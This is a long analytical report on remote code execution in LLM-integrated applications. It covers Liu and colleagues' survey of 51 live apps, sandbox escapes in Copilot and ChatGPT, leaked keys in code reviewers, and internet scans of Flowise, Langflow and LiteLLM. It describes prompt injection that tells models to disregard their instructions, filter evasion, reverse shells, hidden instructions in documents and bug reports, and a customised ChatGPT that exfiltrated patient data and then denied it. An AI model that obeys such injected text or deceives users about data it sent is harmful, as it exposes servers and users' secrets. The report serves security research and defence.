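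The researchers tried to exploit the chains and found 20 vulnerabilities. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of them. Thirteen received CVE entries, six with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Most of the chains were short, averaging two to six functions in each of the first six frameworks, so the developers could probably have found many of these flaws by reading their own code.

### From 453 repositories to 24 applications

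To find public applications that use the faulty functions, the researchers searched GitHub for six function names and found 453 repositories. All six functions belong to LangChain, LlamaIndex or PandasAI. Five answer questions about tables of data, and the sixth is PALChain. The sample therefore consists largely of data analysis tools, and the search did not look for applications built on the other eight frameworks.

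Most repositories that contain a risky function have no public website. Liu and colleagues checked 50 of the 453 by hand and found that 19 contained applications, five of which were running on public sites. All five repositories listed the site's address in their description or README file, so the researchers collected all 2,398 links from those two places across the 453 repositories.

A filter then removed links that were unlikely to lead to the application. It kept a link if the address contained a typical word such as "app", "demo" or "streamlit" (Streamlit is a tool and hosting service for small Python web applications). It also kept a link if the address resembled the repository's name. To measure resemblance, the program turned the name and the address into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words, and calculated the cosine of the angle between them:

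similarity = (name · address) ÷ (length of name vector × length of address vector)

A value near 1 means the two are close in meaning. The filter left 157 links. Of these, 65 led to real applications, and 24 of those applications were usable. That is about one usable application for every 19 repositories.

These 24 are white-box applications, whose source code the testers could read. To find black-box applications, whose code they couldn't read, they had to rely on descriptions. They extracted keywords from the descriptions of the 453 repositories, sorted them into four groups by meaning and kept the top five in each. They combined vague keywords with more specific ones, such as "langchain" with "csv", and searched four application directories and social networks such as Twitter. This produced 136 candidates, of which 27 were usable. Of the applications they tested, 16 matched "data analysis"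 and 14 matched "data science", with some matching both. Such a description doesn't show that an application runs code or uses any of the six functions.

An earlier version of the paper, dated 8 October 2023, describes the applications' sources differently. In that version, the GitHub search produced 16 white-box applications and 11 black-box ones. The researchers call the 11 "unintended" because a README can link to other applications that don't contain the risky function. The directories supplied another 16 black-box applications, plus eight whose source code turned out to be public. The totals are again 24 white-box and 27 black-box, so the published version seems to have regrouped the same applications by whether their code was available. If so, the GitHub search missed at least a third of the white-box applications the researchers eventually found.

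The two versions also differ on one of the six functions. The earlier one lists a function from pandas-llm, a project with five GitHub stars, where the published one lists PALChain. Both report 453 repositories, so one of the lists is probably wrong. This matters little for the results, but anyone trying to repeat the search would need the correct list.

### Five questions for a live application

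The researchers sent each application a series of requests, each of which ruled out a different explanation for what they saw. In *LLM4Shell*, their slides for a talk at Black Hat Asia 2024, Liu, Li and colleagues note that someone has to write software to interact with each website or type the requests by hand. A successful attack took 97 seconds on average, mostly spent interacting with the site, so preparing for each application was probably the slower part.

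The tester first asks the application to do something simple, such as print a number or add two large ones. If the application can't do this, it may be broken, or it may not accept free-form questions. A correct answer shows only that the application works, because a model can often add two numbers without running any code.

The second request is for a result that a model can't plausibly produce by itself. If an application fails either of the first two tests, a person examines it and decides whether to reword the request or give up.

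In the third test, the researchers try to run a harmless system command, such as one that prints a random string. An application that can only do calculations may pass the second test but fail this one, which checks whether the user can access the server's operating system.

If the command doesn't work, the researchers try to get around whatever stopped it. The model may refuse the request or follow the developer's prompt template instead, or the software that runs the code may reject certain functions. A tester has to consider both possibilities, because the obstacles varied across the frameworks tested. LangChain's table agent needed no evasion. In LlamaIndex, a plain request failed, but the attack worked once the researchers told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. In PandasAI, the attack worked only when a request evaded both the model's instructions and the code filter.

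The fifth test checks whether the server can contact a machine the researchers control. If it can, an attacker can download more software onto the server or send data out. Without that connection, the attacker can still run commands but may be able to do less with them. When a server passed this test, the researchers then tested whether they could take control of the server.

### Output that no program produced

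The second test is necessary because language models can write convincing output for commands that never ran. A model was trained on many examples of commands followed by their results, so when a user asks for the contents of a folder, it may reply with a believable but made-up list of files. A tester who mistakes that list for real output will report a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

Liu and colleagues asked one of their target applications to print lines 5 to 10 of a file called `test.py`, and it returned something that looked like code but seemed odd. They contacted the developer, reviewed the source, and found that the application could not run code. The model had made up the file's contents. Cyber Defense Magazine's *Fake (Hallucinated) Remote Code Execution (RCEs) in LLM Applications* warns that people new to testing AI systems can easily confuse invented results with real ones.

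To rule this out, the researchers asked for the SHA-256 hash of a random string. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that turns any text into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text changes the result completely, and there is no shortcut to calculating it. A computer can calculate the hash almost instantly, but a model that guesses has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of being right. The researchers calculated the correct hash on their own computer and compared it with the application's answer.

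The string has to be random because hashes of common words appear on many websites. A model might have memorised one or, if it can search the web, looked it up. The researchers acknowledge that an online lookup could occasionally defeat the test, although that is unlikely for a string nobody has used before.

Printing a random string is weak evidence on its own, because the correct output is already in the request and a model can simply copy it. It is more convincing after a correct hash has shown that the application runs code somewhere, but even then a model could fill in the expected output after a filter has blocked the command. The outbound connection is conclusive, because text from a model can't make a request reach the researchers' machine unless some software acts on it. Fourteen of the 16 applications with RCE later gave the researchers a command line over such a connection, so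 invented output can't explain those results.

A correct hash also doesn't show where the code ran. The hash will be correct even if the application's server never ran the code, because it ran in the user's browser or in a sandbox on another company's machines.

### Sixteen applications with RCE

Twenty of the 51 applications appeared to run code, and the researchers achieved RCE on 16 of those 20. On one other application, they could inject database commands but not run code on the server.

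A plain request to run a command was enough to exploit seven of the 16 vulnerable applications. For the other nine, the researchers had to get around the model's instructions, the code restrictions or both. A survey that used only plain requests would have reported 7 vulnerable applications out of 51 instead of 16. In later tests on laboratory copies, Wu and colleagues found an even larger gap between plain and disguised attacks, though they started from flaws they had already confirmed.

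The October 2023 version divides the results by type of application. In this table, the eight public-code applications from the directories count as white-box, as they do in the published paper.

| Result | White-box | Black-box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCE | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| SQL injection only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Application broken | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| No code execution | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Other or unknown obstacle | 0 | 5 | 5 |
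| Restricted user input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Code protected during execution | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All applications | 24 | 27 | 51 |

The researchers found RCE in 54% of the white-box applications and 11% of the black-box ones. They attribute the difference to having source code, which lets a tester see whether there is a flaw and choose a suitable way around any protection. But the groups already differed before testing, because the white-box applications had a known risky function in their code, while most of the black-box ones had only a matching description. Nine of the black-box applications could not run code, compared with two of the white-box ones.

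Selection doesn't explain the whole gap. Excluding applications that were broken or could not run code, the researchers achieved RCE on 13 of 15 white-box applications and 3 of 12 black-box ones. In five of the nine black-box failures, the obstacle was something else or the researchers couldn't identify it. Some of those five applications may well have been vulnerable to someone who knew how they worked.

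A patient attacker could also learn much of this without the source code. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, a paper by IBM researchers, reports that having the code for one of the two targets only made the testing faster. That target, an assistant that resolves bug reports on GitHub, gave detailed feedback even when an attack failed, which an attacker could use to refine a request in a private project before trying it on someone else's. The 3 of 27 is therefore better read as the number of black-box applications compromised in a fairly short test.

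### Why 34 attacks failed

The largest group of failures came from thirteen applications that had internal errors and could not work properly for anyone. These failures don't show whether the applications were secure. The researchers take the errors as a sign that developers were neglecting their applications, some of which were only experiments. A broken application may be vulnerable once its owner repairs it, though the owner may never do so.

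The 11 applications without code execution, nine of them from the black-box group, are safe from this attack because they have no interpreter or shell behind the model. An application that describes itself as a data analyst may just send part of a table to a model, which writes an answer, possibly with wrong totals, without running any code.

Three applications restricted what a user could enter, so the researchers couldn't submit their requests. Such restrictions protect an application only if input can't reach the model another way, such as through an uploaded file. The researchers don't report trying other routes.

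Two applications kept the model's code off the server by running it in the user's browser with Pyodide. They were the only ones among the 51 in which the researchers found protection around code execution. Neither relied on a filter or on a container on the server. Some of the vulnerable applications had filters, because PandasAI includes one, but the researchers bypassed them.

The remaining five failures had various causes, some of them unknown. One cause was that the application allowed too few free requests to complete the attack. An attacker could have avoided this limit by paying for an account or opening several.

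### How the developers responded

Liu and colleagues reported the flaws to the developers of the frameworks and to the owners of all 17 applications they had successfully attacked. Eight of the 11 framework teams answered within one or two days, and the researchers received $1,350 in bug bounties. Repairs took longer than replies, although the developers of PandasAI tried to fix their flaw within a day. In the October 2023 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues wrote that the flaw in LlamaIndex was still open and that framework developers seemed more interested in adding features.

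Application owners varied more in how they responded. Some put a protective measure in place within two hours. Those who replied took two to three days on average, but seven reports had received no answer. The published paper, a year later, gives the same number, so either none of those seven owners replied in that year or the researchers did not update the figure.

The developers of LangChain and LlamaIndex also added warnings about functions that run code, as did Streamlit, which hosts many small applications. But Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes how an owner could follow the official advice and still have a vulnerable server. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, was trying out LangChain's table agent to answer questions about its ratings, and hired the security company Include Security to review the design.

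The agent was one of the functions Liu's team had searched for, and it had a CVE entry. The US National Vulnerability Database recommended upgrading to LangChain 0.0.325 or later, and the security company Snyk gave similar advice. Include Security read the newer code and found that, as with PALChain, LangChain's developers had moved the agent to an experimental directory without removing the flaw. A function with "sanitize" in its name removed only spaces, backticks and the word "python" from the start of the code. Earlier efforts to build a real sandbox had stalled, and a bot had closed the discussions about them. Consumer Reports decided to look for another approach.

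A survey based on version numbers would have missed the flaw in an upgraded copy of this agent, but a test with a harmless command would have found it.

### Testing without permission

Tong Liu's team sent attacks to other people's servers, unlike the teams that tested laboratory copies. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the intruder does no damage. A test that goes wrong can also interrupt a service or expose its users' data.

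The ethics statement in the published paper says the team reported every flaw promptly, kept the applications' names secret and did not disclose its methods or results during reporting. To avoid disturbing the public services, the team used local copies for its experiments on harming other users. The statement doesn't mention asking owners for permission before the tests.

Asking owners for permission first would have changed the sample, which is a serious problem for a study of how common a flaw is among neglected applications. Owners who agree to a test probably care more about security than those who don't, and some would have repaired their application before the test began. Many would never have answered. Seven of the 17 owners didn't respond even to a report that strangers could run code on their server, and a request for permission would probably not have drawn more replies.

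But it justifies only as much intrusion as the measurement needs. A correct hash, a harmless command and one outgoing request would have been enough to establish RCE on most of these servers. The researchers went further and took control of 14 of them, which showed more about the possible damage but also carried more risk. Even some of their simpler commands could expose sensitive information. One lists a server's environment variables, and according to the team's slides, most of these applications kept their secret keys either there or in their code. A command that prints a random string would avoid this risk.

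Publishing attack details can also put unfixed applications at risk. When the October 2023 version of the paper appeared with example requests, seven owners had not replied and LlamaIndex had not fixed its flaw. The team has since added the requests it used to the public LLMSmith repository, which describes the software as a research prototype for educational use. Other researchers need this material to check the work, and some of the framework flaws were already public. The paper withholds the names of the vulnerable applications, but this gives limited protection because it also explains how to find them.

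The IBM team had an easier choice, because the owners of its targets had agreed to the tests. For the GitHub assistant, the owners provided the source code and a separate copy in an isolated environment, so the tests could not disrupt the real service. Such a copy keeps more of the production settings than a fresh installation does. This arrangement isn't available to someone surveying 51 unrelated applications, most of whose owners have no security team.

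### A result from 2023

The conference paper appeared in October 2024, but the attacks are at least a year older. The version of 8 October 2023 already reports 51 applications, 16 with RCE and one with SQL injection. Liu and colleagues later extended the framework analysis from six frameworks and 13 flaws in that version to eight frameworks and 15 flaws by the Black Hat Asia talk in spring 2024, and to 11 frameworks and 20 flaws in the conference paper. The application results are identical in all three, so the team apparently didn't test more applications or retest the first 51.

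Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on live public applications since then. Later surveys of running systems mostly measure something else. For example, Wang and colleagues examined 63,243 public LLM services and counted those affected by any remotely exploitable flaw, whether or not the flaw involved a model.

The closest later evidence comes from IBM's two penetration tests in 2025, both of which found RCE. The GitHub assistant allowed only approved commands, but some of those commands could start other programs, and an attacker could reach them by hiding instructions in a bug report. The second target was a platform on which customers design their own agents. When the testers requested code that would give them control of the server, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote it anyway, and the platform ran it. Tests of two products can't update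 a rate for public applications, but they show that the combination of a compliant model and a weakly isolated interpreter still occurred after 2023, including in commercial products with formal security reviews.

Developers now have an easier way to avoid that combination. *Running in CIRCLE?* points out that they once had to set up their own environment for running a model's code, but by July 2025 they could turn on an interpreter hosted by the model's provider with a single setting. Some developers will have switched and others will have kept their old code, but the 2023 results can't show how many did either.

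A new survey would also need to adapt the tests. An application with a hosted interpreter will return a correct hash, run a harmless command and perhaps contact the tester's machine, all from a disposable computer owned by the provider. By the standards of 2023, this could look like RCE on the application's server. The tester would have to identify which machine made the connection and check whether it holds anything the user wasn't allowed to see.

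## What attackers could do once their code ran

A tester can prove that a server has a remote code execution (RCE) flaw by running one harmless command on it. What an attacker could do with the flaw depends on what the server stores, which other machines it can contact and which account the code runs under. Tong Liu and colleagues measured some of this on the 16 live applications where they achieved RCE, but tried attacks on other users only on copies they had set up themselves. Their results don't measure the damage that real attackers have caused.

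### From one command to administrator access

| Stage | Good evidence for it | Live applications in Tong Liu's study |
|---|---|---|
| A command runs | The server returns a result that a model couldn't have made up | 16 |
| Secrets can be read | A key or password reaches the tester, and the owner confirms it is genuine | No count |
| The server can contact the attacker | A request from the server arrives at the tester's machine | 16 |
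| A planted script runs | The tester's own script has an effect outside the chat | No separate count |
| A reverse shell opens | The tester can type commands over a direct connection | 14 |
| The attacker becomes administrator | An action that only the administrator may take succeeds | 4 |

Theft of secrets is hard to prove because a model can invent a convincing password, just as it can invent a list of files. Tong Liu's team lists what a command could expose, including login settings for other machines, the source code of closed applications, and API keys, which a thief could use to run a paid model at the owner's expense. The team doesn't report how many of the 16 servers exposed each kind.

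A planted script, or backdoor, can let an attacker return without using the chat box again. In the team's last test, the server downloaded and ran a script that opened a reverse shell. The paper describes the resulting control as persistent, but a restart would break the connection, and the paper doesn't report whether the script would then have run again.

Four of the 14 servers with a reverse shell also allowed access as root, the administrator account on Linux. Two of the applications already ran as root, so an attacker's first command would have had full privileges. The other two servers had a faulty SUID setting. SUID makes a program run with its owner's privileges, whoever starts it, so setting it on the wrong root-owned program can give an ordinary user root access. Another passage in the paper and the Black Hat slides by Liu and colleagues attribute all four cases to SUID. The two-and-two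 breakdown is more specific and probably right.

### Two applications without a reverse shell

RCE did not always give the researchers full control. They got a reverse shell on 14 of the 16 servers. The other two both ran applications with public source code.

Blocked connections don't seem to be the reason. The team tested for outgoing connections only on servers that had already run a command, and 16 applications passed, so these are presumably the same 16 that ran commands. These two servers may fall under the paper's lowest level of RCE, where only certain commands work, but the paper doesn't explain what stopped the team. The servers may have lacked a program that the script needed or ended each process after a few seconds.

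In the slides, RCE counts as "full" rather than "limited" if the server can make an outgoing connection. All 16 applications would count as full by that standard, although the researchers never got a command line on two of them. Those two servers were still in danger, because an attacker who can run commands and send data out can steal a server's keys without a reverse shell.

A reverse shell doesn't necessarily give an attacker control of the whole machine either. On the 10 servers with a shell but no root access, an attacker would have had the permissions of the account that runs the application. That account may not be able to change the operating system or read other accounts' files. But it must be able to read the application's code and keys, and it can often change the code. This access is enough for most attacks on the application and its users.

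### Why outgoing connections matter

Servers usually block incoming connections, except to the few services they offer the public. A reverse shell gets around this because the server itself connects to the attacker, which works unless the owner also restricts outgoing traffic. None of the owners of the 16 applications seems to have blocked these outgoing connections.

Without an outgoing connection, an attacker has to send every command through the chat box, where the model may refuse or alter it, and get the result from the application's answer. With a direct connection, the attacker can send commands and receive results without going through the model.

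A sandbox's network access can affect how much an attacker gains by running code in it. Microsoft's Copilot assistant runs generated Python in a sandbox on Microsoft's machines. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) describes gaining root access to the live sandbox and getting "Absolutely nothing!" from it. The administrator's folder was empty, the container allowed no outgoing traffic, and Microsoft had patched every known way out of it. Microsoft rated the flaw as moderate and paid no bounty.

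Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, also became root in Copilot's sandbox and at first gained just as little. Lahav then found a flaw in a service on the host, the machine that runs the sandbox, and used it to run code there as root. Unlike the sandbox, the host had internet access, so Lahav could send out documents that a user had uploaded to the session. An attacker could also use this connection to send instructions back to the victim's Copilot, which can read the victim's email, files and calendar.

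An attacker could not reach other customers' sandboxes, even from the host. Microsoft fixed the flaw by mid-April 2026 and paid a $48,000 bounty. Lahav recorded the final demonstration after the fix and had to simulate the internet connection to the attacker, so the recording doesn't show a complete attack on the live service.

An attacker's code may still be able to exchange data with the outside when ordinary internet traffic is blocked. Computers find websites by looking up their names in the Domain Name System (DNS), and an attacker can hide small amounts of data in these lookups and their replies. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes this weakness in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had blocked direct connections, but DNS lookups still worked, and the researchers used them to extract user data and to open a remote shell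 that bypassed the model's safety checks.

In one demonstration, a customised version of ChatGPT acted as a personal doctor. It sent a patient's name and medical assessment to the researchers' server, but when the user asked, it said the data had not gone anywhere. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

The security company BeyondTrust (2026) found the same gap in a code sandbox that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had advertised as completely isolated. AWS released a fix on 1 November 2025 but had withdrawn it by mid-November, and in December it decided to change its documentation instead. It closed the gap in April 2026, after BeyondTrust published its findings.

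### What a container still holds

Fengyu Liu and colleagues point out that code running inside an agent's container could steal the agent's API key, delete data from a connected database or shut the service down. They tested only local copies, so they did not show what any live container held.

*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes a live test of CodeRabbit, a service that uses AI to review proposed changes to software. CodeRabbit ran a conventional code-checking tool that could execute files from the project under review, so the attack did not go through the model. In January 2025, Amiet used this flaw to run code on the company's production server and retrieve the container's environment variables. They included API keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models, the address and password of a database, and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub application.

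An attacker could have used the GitHub key from any computer, without a reverse shell or root access to the server, to read and change customers' code, including private projects. Amiet puts the number of repositories at one million. That figure comes from CodeRabbit's website, and Amiet acknowledges that it probably includes repositories on other platforms, which the key wouldn't open. To avoid disrupting the service, Amiet tried the key on only a couple of customer installations and never connected to the database. The test proved that the secrets had leaked, but not how much an attacker could have done with them.

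Qodo Merge, another code reviewer, had the same problem as CodeRabbit. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) reports RCE on a production server and a leaked AWS key with administrator permissions.

An attacker may also be able to use the sandbox's permissions on other systems. AWS gives its code sandbox a role, which is a set of permissions within the customer's cloud account. BeyondTrust's researchers used the role to copy dummy customer records and keys from storage in their own account. The default role in AWS's starter kit allowed much more, including access to every stored secret and full access to one type of database. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that overly broad default permissions could also let an attacker compromise other agents in the same account.

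### What a short-lived sandbox removes

If a sandbox serves one session and then disappears, the attacker's planted scripts and altered files disappear with it. Separate sandboxes also keep the attacker's code away from other users' sessions and from the application's own files. But a stolen API key still works after the sandbox is deleted, until the key expires or its owner cancels it.

According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company had mistakenly left the code-checking tool outside its usual sandbox. It replaced the exposed secrets within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within 12. Its investigation found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

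CodeRabbit's *Our security posture* describes a sandbox that contains one short-lived access token for the repository under review and no other credentials. Code inside can connect to the internet when a tool needs it, but not to CodeRabbit's internal services. This design relies more on limiting what an attacker could steal, whereas Microsoft relied heavily on blocking the network. CodeRabbit claims that an intruder would find "nothing of value", which is a slight overstatement because the token still gives access to one repository. That access could matter if the attacker has submitted a change to someone else's project.

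### How one attack reaches other users

A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, normally affects only the conversation in which the attacker types it. RCE may let an attacker change the application itself. If the attacker's code can edit files that the server uses for everyone, later visitors get the altered version, even though the model hasn't changed.

Tong Liu's team describes three attacks of this kind and set up its own copies of applications to demonstrate them.

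- The researchers replaced an application's answer about a data file with "I don't know!" An attacker could insert false information or malicious links in the same way.
- They altered an application to record the API key that each user entered and send it to the attacker. The application otherwise worked normally, so users had no sign of the theft.
- They made an application demand a "secret token" before anyone could use it, and offer a download that supposedly contained the token. In a real attack, the download would be malware.

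The copies don't show how many of the 16 live applications would have allowed the same attacks. An attacker would need permission to edit the application's files, and the server would have to load the edited version. The 14 reverse shells make this plausible for most of the applications, but the paper doesn't report whether the researchers checked.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains that attackers who break into a web server today often just copy its database, where passwords are scrambled. If they instead altered the login code, they could capture each password as a user entered it. A moderately skilled programmer can already do this by hand, but a single fixed program can't easily automate it because every application's code is different. The paper proposes that an attacker could have a language model find and alter the login code.

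When each user has a separate sandbox, an attacker can't alter the application for everyone, but can still try to get malicious instructions into another user's session. In Lahav's attack, the victim uploads a document with hidden instructions, and the code runs in the victim's own sandbox. In Check Point's attack, the victim pastes in a malicious prompt or opens a malicious customised version of ChatGPT. In both cases the attacker has to trick each victim separately, whereas an altered application can harm everyone who visits until its owner notices.

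## Counting vulnerable servers exposed on the internet

Tong Liu's team had to work out how to attack each of the 51 applications it studied. Security companies can count thousands of servers because they look for one product at a time and usually don't attack it. They tend to publish these counts when a serious flaw in the product becomes known, and news reports sometimes describe all the counted servers as vulnerable.

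### How a scan finds a product

A scanning company tries to connect to a huge number of internet addresses and stores the replies. It then searches them for something that identifies a product, such as the title of its login page. Criminal IP (2026) did this for LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an organisation's requests to many models and stores the keys for them. In April 2026, the company found more than 2,000 servers that had "LiteLLM" in the page title and answered on port 4000, LiteLLM's default.

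A search like this shows only that strangers can reach a server. A scanner usually judges whether the server is vulnerable by comparing its version number with the first release that contains the fix. Criminal IP's query doesn't check versions, but the company still warns that these servers can become "immediately exploitable targets" for one LiteLLM flaw.

Scanners that rely on version numbers can also count safe servers as vulnerable, because some organisations add a fix to an old release without changing its number. A login requirement may also block an attack on a server running a vulnerable version. A server that has several addresses, or changes address between scans, can be counted more than once. Some servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers put online to record attacks. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, uses real vulnerable copies of Langflow as honeypots. A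 scanner would correctly classify them as vulnerable, although no business depends on them.

Scans also miss servers on companies' private networks, which they can't reach. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in about a third of the cloud environments in data from the security company Wiz, so the few thousand gateways on the public internet are probably a small part of the total.

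### Flowise: 12,000 servers of unknown version

Flowise is an open-source tool for building LLM applications by dragging components around a screen. One component connects an application to an external MCP server using settings that the user types in. Flowise ran this text as JavaScript code, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025), the official record of the flaw. The code could open files and start other programs on the server running Flowise.

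The language model doesn't read or write these settings, so an attack on this flaw doesn't go through the model. A count of affected servers measures how widely software for building LLM applications is exposed, not how dangerous it is to run a model's output.

Flowise published its advisory on 15 September 2025 and fixed the flaw in version 3.0.6. VulnCheck detected the first attempts to exploit it more than six months later. VulnCheck had found between 12,000 and 15,000 publicly accessible Flowise servers, but SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* notes that nobody knew how many ran a vulnerable version. SC Media's *Active exploitation of max severity Flowise bug threatens broad compromise* reported the same figure as more than 12,000 servers that "could be compromised".

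Reading the version of every server would not have established how many were vulnerable, because sources disagree about which versions have the flaw. SecurityWeek lists all versions up to 3.0.5. SonicWall's *FlowiseAI Custom MCP Node Remote Code Execution (CVE-2025-59528)* starts the range at a patched build of 2.2.7, so only SecurityWeek's range includes servers running older releases.

Flowise and SonicWall also disagree about logins. Flowise warns in its advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-3gcm-f6qx-ff7p* (2025), that an attacker needs only an API token, whereas SonicWall describes an attack without any login. They could both be right about different servers, since Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists Flowise among tools that require no login unless the owner sets one up. A server running version 3.0.5 with a login would be open only to people with a token.

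VulnCheck detected attempts to exploit the flaw from a single address on Starlink's satellite internet service. SecurityWeek mentions no confirmed victims, so the figure of 12,000 to 15,000 is best read as a rough upper limit on the number of public targets.

### Langflow: thousands exposed, hundreds vulnerable

The Langflow figures suggest that the real number can be far below such a ceiling. About 7,000 Langflow servers were publicly accessible when CVE-2026-5027 became known, according to Daily Security Review's *Langflow CVE-2026-5027*. This flaw lets an attacker upload a file anywhere on the server and then run code. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) reports that in August 2026 VulnCheck could identify only "hundreds" of active servers that were still vulnerable. If the total had stayed near 7,000, that would be at most about one in seven. The comparison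 is loose because the two counts may come from different scans and VulnCheck doesn't specify which flaws its hundreds of servers had.

It is uncertain which Langflow versions are vulnerable. For CVE-2026-5027, The Stack (2026) gives 1.9.0 as the fixed release and Daily Security Review gives 1.10.0. The developers had not confirmed which release fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-0768. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* (2026) therefore recommended version 1.12.0 or later and called the upgrade "necessary but unverified".

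Servers whose owners followed that advice were soon out of date again. On 28 October 2026, IBM, which owns Langflow, announced four more flaws. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Langflow* that they affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and that only 1.13.0 fixes them. An attacker needs no account to exploit the two most severe, one of which allows code execution. A version scan the day after the announcement would have classed nearly all servers as vulnerable, including many that the same scan would have classed as up to date two days earlier, even though nothing on them would have changed.

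A version scan can also count a compromised server as safe. CVE-2026-33497, which Langflow's developers fixed in 1.7.1, lets anyone read the secret key that signs the server's login tokens. An attacker with the key can log in as administrator and then run code through Langflow's ordinary features. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) advises owners to upgrade and then replace the key. If they only upgrade, a stolen key may still work.

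### Lists of exploited flaws

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used and sets a deadline for federal agencies to fix each one. When it added CVE-2025-3248 in Langflow, it gave agencies three weeks, until 26 May 2025, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). VulnCheck keeps a similar list, which by August 2026 included 12 Langflow flaws, 11 of them added that year. CISA had listed six of the 12.

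| Langflow flaw | VulnCheck listed it | CISA listed it | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 0 |

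A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is therefore weak evidence that attackers aren't using it. A listing shows that at least one attack happened, but it doesn't give the number of attacks or victims.

None of the 12 descriptions on VulnCheck's list mentions a language model, though they are too short to rule out that one is involved. An attacker can exploit CVE-2025-3248 without logging in, by sending code straight to a Langflow function that is supposed to check it. The file upload flaw and the theft of the signing key also need only ordinary web requests. All three attacks would work on a Langflow server with no model connected.

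### LiteLLM: one in ten with an open door

Wiz tested how public LiteLLM servers were configured instead of relying on their version. Of 3,074 servers, 9.6% either accepted a well-known default administrator key or required no login. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) dates the scan to February 2026 and reports 294 such servers, of which 191 (6.2% of all those scanned) required no login. The other 103 (3.4%) must have accepted the key.

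This is stronger evidence than a version number, because it records how each server responded to the first step of an attack. The next step is to run code, which LiteLLM lets an administrator do by submitting Python that filters requests. Shriki found that the server ran this code as root. On servers where anyone could become administrator, anyone could presumably have run code this way, but the 9.6% counts logins, not successful commands.

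Upgrading would not have protected all of these servers. The developers have fixed the flaw in the filters and stopped LiteLLM from making every visitor an administrator when no login is set up. But an administrator can still register a local MCP server, which LiteLLM then starts as a program on its own machine. The Hacker News (2026) describes this as a deliberate feature that the patches leave in place, and reports that the security company Obsidian used it to open a reverse shell on version 1.88.0. So anyone who can log in with the default key can probably still run code on an upgraded server.

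The 9.6% may be slightly too high for real organisations, because decoys could make up a larger share of the 294 than of the 3,074. A decoy is useful only if attackers can get into it, and some of Wiz's own accept the default key. The scan was also ten months old by December 2026, and some owners will have changed their settings after Wiz published the result in September.

Shriki gives a second count, for a flaw in how LiteLLM checks logins to its MCP tools. The check accepted any made-up token, and Wiz confirmed that the flaw worked on "hundreds" of public servers. This is not a count of RCE, because what an attacker can do after getting in depends on which tools the organisation has connected. Calling a calendar tool would reveal appointments, and calling a tool with access to files might let the attacker read and change them.

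In both LiteLLM cases, the attacker sends requests directly to the gateway without involving the models behind it, so a better-behaved model would not prevent the attack.

### What attackers did on decoys

Most public evidence about real attacks on this software comes from decoys. Reiter and colleagues recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts to exploit three different flaws in VulnCheck's Langflow decoys. Attackers can break into the same decoy repeatedly, so this figure is not a count of victims. SecurityWeek (2026) describes the same 15,000 as attacks on vulnerable "Langflow instances", which makes this easy to miss.

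VulnCheck put a decoy online on 12 May 2026, and eight days later an attacker used CVE-2026-5027 to get a command line on it. Over the next ten days, the attacker installed a remote-control program and an hourly scheduled task. The attacker then ran a script that took about 20 seconds to collect passwords and keys and send them to another server. By 8 June, the decoy had an open connection to a chat server through which the attacker could send it commands.

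The second attacker got in on 22 April 2026 through CVE-2025-3248, a year after it was fixed. They installed software to mine the cryptocurrency Monero, switched off the system's audit log and used another Langflow flaw to plant a second program. On 24 June they began using the decoy to scan for new targets, and the next day they connected from it to another machine. An owner who noticed only the mining might have thought it was just a cost problem, although the attacker had by then controlled the server for weeks.

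Attackers also adapt their methods to LLM software. On LiteLLM decoys, Wiz saw them read the administrator key from the running program's memory because it was not in any file. Others exploited CVE-2026-42271, a flaw in a feature for testing connections to MCP servers. They submitted a fake server whose start-up command installed a miner and then gave the expected reply, so the test appeared to succeed. On Langflow, one attacker hid a miner in a folder named like the one Claude Code creates, where an administrator might overlook it.

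The attackers are usually unknown. Wiz writes that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine CVE-2026-42271 with a second flaw to bypass the login. For most other attacks, the evidence is a list of internet addresses. CrowdSec counted 275 addresses trying to steal Langflow's signing key in the second half of August 2026. Of the 251 addresses it examined more closely, 157 belonged to a single Amazon data centre region in Dublin, so a few people renting many machines could account for most of the traffic.

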